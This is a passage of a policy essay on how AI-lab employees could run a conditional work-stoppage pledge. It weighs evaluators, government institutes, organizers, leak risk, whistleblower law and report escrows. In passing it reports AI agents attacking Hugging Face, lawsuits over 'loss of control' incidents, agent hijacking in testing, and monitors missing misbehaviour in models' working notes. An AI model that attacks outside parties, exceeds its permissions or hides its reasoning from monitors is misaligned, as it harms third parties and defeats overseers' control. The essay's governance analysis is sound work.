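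OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but the published terms support at least part of his complaint.

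METR's terms at Anthropic would make a pledge clause that cites METR's findings fairly workable, because METR could publish that a threshold had been crossed without asking permission. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, while METR's place in Anthropic's offices depends on an agreement that Anthropic entered voluntarily.

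A pledge that covers three labs would also treat them unfairly. Evaluators will find more at a lab that gives them computers and desks than at one that keeps them out, so the trigger is more likely to fire against the more open lab. A company that noticed this would have a new reason to refuse access. The pledge could add that the trigger also fires if a lab expels its evaluators or breaks a public promise to admit them. This would be easy to check, though signatories might not want to risk their jobs over a contract dispute.

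Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect real decisions about AI development. An employee pledge would make the findings matter a great deal, so a company that knew about the pledge might resist giving evaluators access.

The arrangement also makes split verdicts more likely, because four organizations at OpenAI will examine different questions and may publish different impressions of the same model. The clause should therefore name one organization, and a successor in case the first closes, loses its access or refuses to comment.

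### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Competent evaluators may still shade their findings to please the companies they examine. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

Gujarat required certain polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose a customer. In a two-year experiment with the regulator, Duflo and her colleagues randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules.

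Under the new rules, plants no longer chose their auditors. Auditors were assigned at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports matched the engineers' results.

Under the old system, auditors often reported false results. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors gave figures just under the legal limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut the most.

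The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements helped most. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could fine them or shut them down. Engineers can measure smoke again and compare the figures, but as the GPT-5.6 Sol case shows, repeating an AI evaluation might just produce the same argument over how to count cheating.

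AI evaluators are funded differently from the Gujarat auditors. METR raised about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026 and took no fees from the labs, so it could survive the loss of any one company's cooperation. It also criticized Anthropic's staff survey, which suggests that it will find fault with a company that gives it access. Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to the labs. One developer told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had paid some private consultants for their work, but that payment never depended on what they found. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

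The company being examined picks all of these evaluators, as companies did under the old Gujarat system. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't remove evaluators' fear of losing access.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, claimed in November that the problem already extends well beyond auditors. He said numerous safety groups privately agreed with a public attack on Anthropic but felt unable to sign it because they feared for their relationships or future funding (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Hendrycks had signed the attack himself, and his claim is hard to check because he didn't name the groups. Still, pledge signatories who believed him would not accept a "not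 fired" verdict based on a report by one of Anthropic's chosen evaluators.

Signatories can't fully copy the Gujarat reforms because they have no power to send a randomly chosen evaluator into Lab A. They can ask the panel to give more weight to evaluators that took no money from the lab and could publish without its approval. If the model is publicly available, they could also pay a second team to repeat an important test. A government could require labs to accept randomly assigned evaluators as a condition of operating.

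### Government institutes between ministers and the law

Safety institutes avoid the problem of fees because taxpayers fund them. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government department for science and technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce.

Both have strong technical staff. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent itself and built an attack that worked about half the time, which few panels of five people could do.

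But OpenAI describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary, so the institutes depend on companies for access much as METR does. When OpenAI released its model GPT-5.5, it said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards. The British institute couldn't properly test whether the final version worked, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports, so the public had only OpenAI's word. If a pledge's trigger had depended on whether GPT-5.5 had its promised safeguards, the institute could not have determined whether the trigger had fired.

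The institutes' published findings also tend to be scores. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* summarizes the first test that the British and American institutes ran together, on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90% of the cyber tasks below expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level, and the institutes compared it with earlier models. Those figures are useful to a specialist, but they don't show whether the model has crossed a company's danger threshold. A pledge that cited them would need someone to make that judgment.

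A signatory who wants to rely on an institute should also ask who sees its drafts. The company may check them for trade secrets, and the ministry may want to consider their political effects. METR disclosed its publication terms in the GPT-5.6 Sol post, and people writing a pledge should expect similar openness from an institute before they cite it.

A government can change an institute's purpose without closing it. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The staff continued to test dangerous capabilities, and the new names don't prove that their judgment got worse, but the 
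changes show how little the institutes control their own priorities. A government that wants AI companies to invest and grow will not welcome a finding that leads their researchers to stop work.

Political pressure can also work against a lab, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 showed. Officials in such a dispute might be glad to publish a finding that hurts the lab. Signatories should be most willing to accept an official finding when it goes against what the government seems to want, for example when a government institute raises an alarm about a company that ministers have praised.

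Legal powers would solve part of the access problem. When California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", it gained a way to seek internal documents that a voluntary agreement doesn't provide. But lawsuits take years, and employees who sign a pledge need to know within days or weeks whether its trigger has fired.

California may soon have faster tools. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released a report that recommends independent monitors in AI labs and emergency shutdown orders when a catastrophe is imminent. It also calls for the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train more powerful successors on their own. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations, but Hashim and colleagues note that the legislature may not pass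 them.

Monitors with a legal right to be in the building would be much better sources for a pledge than evaluators whom Lab A can send away. They would still answer to elected officials, but Lab A couldn't threaten to end their access, and they could ask for documents it would rather not show. The law's text would determine whether they could publish their findings, so an organizer should read it before naming the monitors in a pledge.

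A shutdown order would be an unusually clear trigger because it would have a date, an official text and an obvious author, and every signatory could learn of it at the same time. But the law would already require the lab that received the order to stop the work, so its staff's pledge would add little unless the lab disobeyed or won a delay in court. The order would matter more to signatories at the other two labs, who could stop work even though it didn't cover their employers. It would also come very late, since the proposal reserves it for imminent catastrophe, and most people who sign a pledge hope to act well before that.

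## Leaving the decision to the organizer

Unlike an evaluator or a safety institute, the organizer has already agreed to work on the pledge. She doesn't need a lab's permission to start, and she can reach everyone who signed. When the rumor about Lab A spreads, many of the 400 signatories will write to her first to ask whether they must stop work, and she could easily answer them.

If the organizer decided whether the trigger had fired, she would be acting as a judge rather than an administrator. Her administrative work is to check that each signatory works at one of the labs, keep the list of names, count signatures and send notices. Another careful person with the same records should arrive at the same count and could find a mistake in hers. To decide whether the trigger had fired, she would have to judge whether engineers at Lab A are "using" the model and whether the lab's safeguards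 are the ones it promised. Careful people may disagree about these questions after reading the same test report, and no record will show who is right.

Administrators do need some judgment, since they may have to decide whether a contractor or someone on long leave counts as an employee. But a sentence in the pledge can settle most such questions, and a few doubtful cases matter only if the count is very close.

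### What two open letters asked of their organizers

In 2026, AI employees placed considerable trust in the organizers of an open letter, but only as administrators. In February, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to refuse, as Anthropic had, to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, the organizers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They verified signatures and let people sign anonymously.

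Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that over 450 people had signed and that about half of them withheld their names. The public therefore had to take the organizers' word for more than 200 of the signatures. The total later reached nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

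Anonymity of this kind protects a signer from her employer and the public, but not from the organizer, who has to learn who she is to verify her. An open letter's organizer can delete signers' identifying details after checking them, but a pledge's organizer has to keep them, perhaps for years, so that she can send 400 people a verdict and ask whether they accept it. This makes her list more dangerous than anything a letter's organizer needs to hold.

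The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement to the US government, was an employees' initiative that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organize. The website of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) listed signatories with their employers, so anyone could check the organizers' count. Andrew Trask searched the page for each company's name and found 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. If a pledge keeps its signatories secret, outsiders can't check the count this way, so a second person needs to be able to see the list.

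The July organizers also changed how at least one signatory was listed. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said that he had signed with his real name, but the organizers thought it would be cooler to list him as roon. This was harmless on a petition that his company supported, but if an organizer took similar liberties with a pledge, somebody could lose their job.

Employers had some influence too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That may have helped the petition, since its signatories wanted companies and the government to cooperate. With a pledge, the same kind of influence would mean that Lab A had helped write the trigger. An organizer also couldn't count on keeping the drafting secret, because Bloomberg reported on the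 petition while employees were still passing it around, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

Neither group of organizers had to rule on an event. The February signatories made a demand but promised nothing, so nobody had to decide whether Google's own deal with the Pentagon in April obliged them to act. The July statement didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that some outside experts believed at the time that the attack on Hugging Face might have crossed OpenAI's "critical" danger threshold. The statement's organizers didn't have to answer that question, but an organizer who had agreed to judge a pledge's trigger might have had to answer it within days.

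### Why signatories might want her to rule

An organizer could rule within hours, while even a prompt panel would need several days and a vote about two weeks. If Lab A announced on a Friday morning that its new model had reached the highest threshold and would spend the weekend writing code without the promised safeguards, she could publish a verdict by lunchtime. She also can't deadlock, and she costs little. At the 1% risk of a leak per reader assumed earlier, a secret document would have a 1% chance of leaking if only she read it, compared with about 5% for a panel of five.

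The organizer loses most of her speed advantage over a panel if the evidence is secret. She will probably need as long as a panel would to get a test report out of Lab A, and she may not understand it. She is most useful as a judge when the facts are public and simple, but almost anyone could decide those cases.

The organizer also has the advantage of knowing what the words were meant to cover. Suppose she wrote "using" with daily engineering work in mind and remembers agreeing with her co-drafters that a two-day trial wouldn't count. A panel would have to guess what the drafters meant.

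But the signatories agreed to the text, and they may have understood it differently. People who signed the July statement understood it in different ways. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" if humanity is to survive. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

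Some of this vagueness may have been deliberate. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, complained about the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected it was meant to make ordinary readers think of today's security problems and signatories think of human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous on purpose, but defended it on the grounds that softer language attracts more signatures. Neither spoke for the organizers, but any organizer who has to find 400 signatories will be tempted to use vague language. If she later decides whether the trigger has fired, she will be settling a question she left open, and some people may have signed only because it was open.

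The drafters can record their understanding of the trigger without making the organizer the judge. They could attach half a dozen worked examples to the pledge, such as "a two-day trial by a dozen engineers is not use". Everyone would see the examples before signing, and whoever decides could apply them.

### What one judge is exposed to

Lab A could pressure a single organizer in many ways. It could sue her for encouraging its staff to break their contracts, and even a weak case would take up her time and savings. Its lawyers could also ask the court for her records, which include the signers' names. It could offer her a job on its safety team, perhaps sincerely. It could find an embarrassing message from years ago and pass it to a reporter. Or it could wait until she gets tired of running the pledge in her evenings.

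Suppose Lab A has a 10% chance of neutralizing any given person by such means, including an organizer who decides alone. Its chance of neutralizing at least three members of a five-person panel would be less than 1%, as long as success with one member doesn't make success with another more likely.

The organizer's attachment to the pledge can also distort her judgment. She may be too eager to use it, or she may fear that one false alarm would end the pledge and save it for a clearer case. If she thinks a false alarm is twice as bad as a missed trigger, she should rule "fired" only when she is at least 67% sure. If she thinks a missed trigger is three times as bad as a false alarm, 25% is enough. Two honest organizers who weigh the errors in these two ways would announce opposite verdicts even if both put the chance at 50%, and the signatories might never learn why.

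Combining the two roles creates a further problem. As administrator, she can ask how many signatories are willing to stop work. If the answer is 260, she knows from the cascade calculation that the stoppage would probably collapse. She may then rule "not fired" to spare everyone the humiliation, and Lab A would be cleared because its critics were afraid to stop work. Whoever judges the trigger shouldn't see that number before ruling.

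Even if an organizer avoids these problems, the signatories may not follow her, particularly if they never agreed that she should decide. Britain's coal miners had a dispute of this kind in 1984.

### The miners' strike of 1984–85

On 6 March 1984 the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's state-owned mines, announced that it would close 20 pits and cut 20,000 jobs. Miners in Yorkshire were already walking out over the planned closure of Cortonwood colliery. Their union, the National Union of Mineworkers (NUM), had a strong regional structure, and its Yorkshire leaders had something close to a conditional pledge. In January 1981, 85.6% of the Yorkshire members who voted had backed a strike if any pit was threatened with closure on economic grounds.

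The Yorkshire leaders decided that the condition had now been met. The union's national executive approved their strike on 8 March under Rule 41, which let regions strike with its permission. On 12 March the NUM's president, Arthur Scargill, called on every other region to join, without a national ballot.

| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 1981 | Yorkshire miners, on striking over any economic closure | 85.6% in favor |
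| January 1982, October 1982 and March 1983 | NUM members nationally, on striking over closures and pay | A minority in favor each time, with 55% needed |
| 15–16 March 1984 | Miners at Bevercotes, a Nottinghamshire pit | About two to one against striking |
| 19 April 1984 | NUM delegates, on whether to hold a national ballot | 69 to 54 against |
| Summer 1984 | Nottinghamshire union elections | 27 of 31 newly elected officials opposed the strike |
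| 1985 | South Derbyshire miners, on joining a breakaway union | 51% in favor |

The leaders gave several reasons for not holding a ballot. Scargill argued that the Coal Board was closing pits region by region, so the union should at first respond region by region too, as its rules allowed. Mick McGahey, the vice-president, said "we shall not be constitutionalised out of a strike" and predicted that regions would join the strike as they saw others do so. The three lost ballots must also have made a fourth look risky. Scargill later wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the April conference to approve a ballot and had prepared leaflets for a "yes" campaign.

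The strike didn't spread to every area. Almost all miners in Yorkshire, Scotland, South Wales, Kent and the North East went on strike. But Nottinghamshire's miners had voted against a regional strike, and most of them kept working. Those who did could say they were respecting the only vote they had been given. Most miners in Leicestershire, South Derbyshire and a few other areas also kept working. Across the country, more than a fifth of miners worked from the start.

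Some of them went to court, and in September 1984 a High Court judge ruled that the NUM had broken its own constitution by calling a national strike without a ballot. He also found that the Yorkshire vote was "too remote in time", and that the membership had changed too much since then, to justify a strike call. He barred the union from disciplining members who crossed picket lines. Scargill called the ruling interference by an unelected judge. The court fined him £1,000 and the union £200,000. When the union refused to pay, the court ordered its assets seized. In Scotland, where miners had voted locally by a show of hands, a court held that the regional union had followed its rules, and its funds were protected from seizure.

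The national leaders tried to create a new power to discipline regional officials who opposed them, but working miners stopped this with an injunction. The strike ended in defeat on 3 March 1985. That December, working miners from Nottinghamshire and South Derbyshire formally founded a rival, the Union of Democratic Mineworkers.

The split had other causes besides the missing ballot. Nottinghamshire's pits were relatively productive, so its miners had less reason to fear closure. Pickets from Yorkshire arrived on 6 March, before the county had voted, and some of the picketing was violent. The government had stockpiled coal and used the police to protect working miners. A wealthy property developer, David Hart, helped organize and pay for the working miners' lawsuits, and the Coal Board's chairman encouraged the new union.

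A national ballot might also have gone against the strike, as the previous three had. If miners had voted for the strike, some in Nottinghamshire would surely have kept working anyway, but they would have found it harder to claim that the rules supported them.

Most miners in Leicestershire also worked through the strike, yet they voted to stay in the NUM. Their local leaders had never tried to enforce the strike, while the national union had tried to punish Nottinghamshire's officials. One county is weak evidence, but it suggests that a group can survive a disputed ruling more easily than an attempt to force the losers to obey it.

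A pledge's organizer would be in a better position than Scargill if the text named her as judge, because every signatory would have accepted her in that role before the event. She would not have this advantage if the text named no judge and she stepped in because somebody had to. The court's objection to the Yorkshire vote applies whoever decides, because a pledge can also outlast its signatories. Asking signatories to renew it every year would prevent a dispute over whether a promise made in 2026 still binds people in 2029.

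The working miners were also concentrated in a few coalfields, where each could see that his neighbors were working too. Doubts about a verdict could spread through Lab A in the same way.

### Powers an organizer can hold safely

When a credible report arrives, the organizer can open a case by sending the decider the question in the pledge's exact words, with the date and the name of the lab. She shouldn't be allowed to rephrase the question or tell the decider how many people are ready to stop work. Any 20 signatories should also be able to open a case, just as they can call a vote.

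The organizer can also keep the case moving by reminding panel members of the deadline and calling up alternates in the order the pledge lists. She doesn't need to keep the list of names herself if an outside body holds it under an information escrow, which releases the names only when a set condition is met.

The organizer is naturally suited to publishing the verdict because signatories already know where to find her announcements. She should post the decider's text word for word at a time set in advance. The panel's chair should also be able to post it, in case the organizer disappears or dislikes the result. Afterwards, she can count how many signatories accept the verdict, while a second person with access to the list checks her total.

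The organizer could announce one kind of trigger without consulting anyone. If the pledge says that the trigger fires when California publishes a shutdown order against one of the three labs, she only has to confirm that the order is genuine and post a link to it.

The pledge should name a deputy who can do all of this. If Lab A hires the organizer during a case, the deputy can take over the same day, and the decider can keep working from the evidence it already has.

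## Getting confidential evidence to the decider

The proof that Lab A has triggered the pledge is probably a test report or a set of logs that belongs to Lab A. An engineer who gives it to an outsider can lose her job and face a lawsuit, but if nobody does, the decider has only the rumor. The choice of decider affects how many people have to see the evidence, and so how much an engineer risks by supplying it.

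### How many people have to see it

If each of n readers independently has a probability q of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The earlier comparison of a panel with a vote assumed that each reader's chance of leaking, q, was 1%. If readers are more careful and q is 0.5%, the chance of a leak is about 2.5% for a panel of five and about 87% for a vote of 400. Halving q roughly halves the panel's risk but does little to reduce the vote's. To bring the risk for 400 readers down to 5%, q would have to be about one in 7,800.

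| Decider | Who must see the secret evidence | Chance of a leak if q is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of the signatories | All 400, unless they vote on a summary | 87% |
| Panel | Five members | 2.5% |
| External evaluator | A team such as METR's six staff at Anthropic | 3% |
| Organizer who decides alone | One person | 0.5% |

Signatories avoid most of the risk if they vote on a summary, but whoever writes the summary has a large influence on the result. A panel's alternates should see none of the evidence until they take a seat, because a member who drops out will still know what she has read.

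The organizer has the lowest figure in the table, but she may also hold the list of signatories. A court order or stolen laptop could then expose both the evidence and the names, so even an organizer who decides alone should store the two separately. The formula also assumes that readers leak independently, but if five panel members keep the report in one shared folder, a single stolen password exposes it.

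The company has agreed to let an evaluator inside the lab see the evidence, an advantage the table doesn't show. Under METR's terms at Anthropic, an engineer there can tell METR about a missing safeguard without breaking a rule, but she would break one by telling the panel. METR can't simply pass on what she said, so the signatories still depend on what METR is allowed to publish.

### What American law protects

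Staff at AI companies sign confidentiality agreements, and an employer can dismiss or sue someone who breaks one. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that these agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help these employees. Those laws protect people who report violations of the law, and the risks that worried the 13 weren't illegal yet.

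A pledge can have the same problem. If its trigger is that a model has become too dangerous, an engineer with proof may have no violation to report. The trigger in the running example is more likely to involve a violation. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Lab A promised its safeguards in that framework and is using the model without them, it may be breaking the law. Drafters can therefore make the evidence safer to report by tying the trigger to what the lab has published under SB 53.

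The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects an engineer from liability under trade-secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. But this immunity doesn't stop her employer from dismissing her, and it may not stop a lawsuit for breach of contract.

SB 53 forbids retaliation only against employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking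 SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An ordinary engineer who notices that a monitor is switched off probably isn't covered. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which covers more employees but protects only reports of suspected legal violations.

Organizers of AI staff have pointed out that the National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activity" by workers. It would probably cover signatories who discuss whether their safety team has enough staff, but it generally doesn't protect someone who discloses trade secrets. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the end of the world probably wouldn't count as a change in working conditions. A general disaster counts only if it harms working conditions more than it harms everything else.

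A pending federal bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would fill much of the gap that Sayidali and colleagues describe. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill covers current and former employees as well as contractors. It also counts a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger as a violation, even if the company broke no other law. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and sue in federal court for her job back and double her lost wages. No employment contract could waive these rights.

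Six senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. One of them, Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

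| Law | Whom it covers | Who may receive the evidence | Would it protect giving evidence to a private panel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | Government officials and attorneys | Possibly, if the panel's lawyer receives it, but not against dismissal |
| SB 53 | Employees who handle safety risks | State attorney general, federal authorities and certain people in the company | No |
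| National Labor Relations Act | Most employees, but not supervisors | Coworkers and others, about working conditions | Not if the evidence is a trade secret |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Employees, former employees and contractors | The company, regulators, the Justice Department and Congress | Apparently not |

The last row's list of recipients comes from PolicySoup's summary of the bill, *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview*. None of these laws clearly protects an engineer who gives secret evidence to five private individuals. The best argument for protection is that one of the five is a lawyer and the engineer is reporting a suspected violation. But the immunity might not cover the lawyer passing the evidence to the panel's machine-learning researchers, and no court has ruled on a panel like this. Signatories at Google DeepMind's London office would need separate advice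 on British law.

Even a worker the law protects may be unable to prove that her employer retaliated. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders have the same difficulty with OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times, traces the events back to a story published by the news site The Information on 1 September. The story claimed that a new technique made OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI was investigating the leak.

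OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Security officers saw that some of the chats had disappearing messages turned on. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers about a week later. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

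OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that it had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in a public letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It later told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason it dismissed them.

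The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. METR had hired Greenblatt to help investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had communicated with him on Signal as well as OpenAI's Slack. Balesni says that he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed the company's secrets before sharing it.

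Wang says the only reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and she says she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman has since said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is hard to tell what it objected to. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

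Nobody has publicly established who the site's source was, whether any of the three gave Greenblatt a secret, or what the larger breach of trust was. According to Astral Codex Ten, the accusations now look false, and OpenAI was probably angry about the leak and fired people close to it to make a point. This is plausible, but it is a guess by a writer who wants AI staff to organize. The deleted messages can't settle the matter, and they might have been the researchers' best defense if the researchers are telling the truth. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom. It is unclear whether the company answered.

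Whichever account is right, an engineer at Lab A can learn from the case that permission to talk to an outsider may not protect her later, and that her employer may treat ordinary privacy settings as a sign of guilt. If she passes something on and Lab A can't identify her, it may dismiss a colleague instead.

The case may also make it harder to get evidence through approved channels. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. An evaluator based inside Lab A will learn much less if no one there wants to be seen talking to it.

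### Going through a lawyer

Companies can identify a source even if nobody leaks her name. Astral Codex Ten notes that they check how often each employee opened a leaked document, because someone agonizing over whether to report it tends to reread it. They also look for people who complained internally first. According to the House Democrats' letter, two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. If either had later gone to an outsider, both would have been obvious suspects.

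Psst, a nonprofit that gives legal advice to concerned tech workers, is meant to help people avoid such mistakes. A worker messages it on Signal from a personal device with no employer software, and a lawyer replies in a confidential conversation. An engineer with evidence for a pledge's panel could use a service like this.

1. She contacts the lawyer before she copies, forwards or reopens anything.
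2. She explains what she knows and how she learned it. The lawyer works out which laws cover her and how many colleagues could have known the same thing.
3. With her consent, her lawyer tells the panel's lawyer what kind of evidence exists, without naming her or handing over any documents.
4. The panel asks Lab A for that evidence. If Lab A provides it, the engineer has nothing more to do.
5. If Lab A refuses, she and her lawyer decide whether to report to the attorney general, give the panel a written summary, or stop there.

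If the panel asked Lab A a pointed question in the fourth step, Lab A would know that somebody has talked. The panel can hide the question in a standard list of perhaps 30 that it sends to all three labs in every case. This adds a few days, and Lab A may refuse to answer any of the questions. The panel would then have to rely on a summary by the engineer's lawyer, who may not understand the technology.

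Some insiders aren't sure whether what they have seen matters. The AI Whistleblower Initiative offers a service called Third Opinion that lets them consult outside experts without revealing secrets. For example, an engineer could ask how much misbehavior a monitor would miss if it read a model's final messages but not its working notes. The answer could keep her from risking her job over something harmless, or show her that a problem her team dismissed is serious.

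Third Opinion can't give the panel any evidence about Lab A, since the experts never learn which company or system the question concerns. It also works poorly when the danger depends on a secret detail, because leaving that detail out may make the question too vague for a useful answer.

### Holding reports until there are several

An engineer may be willing to report a missing safeguard if a colleague does too, but not to go first. The kind of escrow that could hold the signatories' names can also hold reports, as the law professor Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed in *Information Escrows* (2012). In one of their examples, a complaint of sexual harassment stays private until somebody else accuses the same person.

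The nonprofit Callisto built a system like this for survivors of sexual assault. A survivor enters details that identify the perpetrator, such as a phone number or a social media account, and the system encrypts and stores them. If another survivor names the same person, the system detects the match, and a lawyer contacts each survivor to explain their options. Neither has to go to the police or meet the other.

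For a pledge, reports would match if they concerned the same lab and the same part of the trigger, such as "Lab A, monitoring switched off". The intermediary should be a lawyer who can't read the reports until they match, so that a court order before then would reveal little of use.

The condition shouldn't require too many reports. Suppose employees decide independently, and each one who knows about the missing safeguard has a 2% chance of reporting it alone but a 10% chance of putting a report in escrow.

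| How the panel hears about it | 40 employees know | 10 employees know |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody reports alone | 55% | 18% |
| Escrow releases at two reports | 92% | 26% |
| Escrow releases at three reports | 78% | 7% |

With these invented figures, an escrow that needs two reports works better than relying on lone volunteers in both cases. One that needs three does worse when only ten employees know, which matters because few people know the most closely guarded facts. Two is therefore a sensible threshold. The escrow should also let an engineer release her own report at any time, in case nobody else files one.

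Two matching reports may come from the same source. If both engineers heard about the missing safeguard from the same colleague, the panel has only one secondhand account. The lawyer should ask each engineer how she knows before the panel treats the reports as corroborating each other.

### How much the verdict should reveal

The panel can still expose the source when it explains its ruling. Suppose 40 people at Lab A have seen the test report. If the panel says only that it relied on the report, Lab A has 40 suspects. If it adds that a monitor was off at weekends, which only six of them knew, Lab A has six. If it also quotes a remark from a meeting that three of the six attended, Lab A has three, at least two of whom may be innocent.

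A bare verdict, just "fired" or "not fired", gives Lab A almost no information to use, but signatories may not accept it. For example, a bare verdict might convince 280 of the 400 signatories, while one with reasons convinces 320. Under the original cascade calculation, nobody would then stop work after the bare verdict, but all 320 would stop after the one with reasons.

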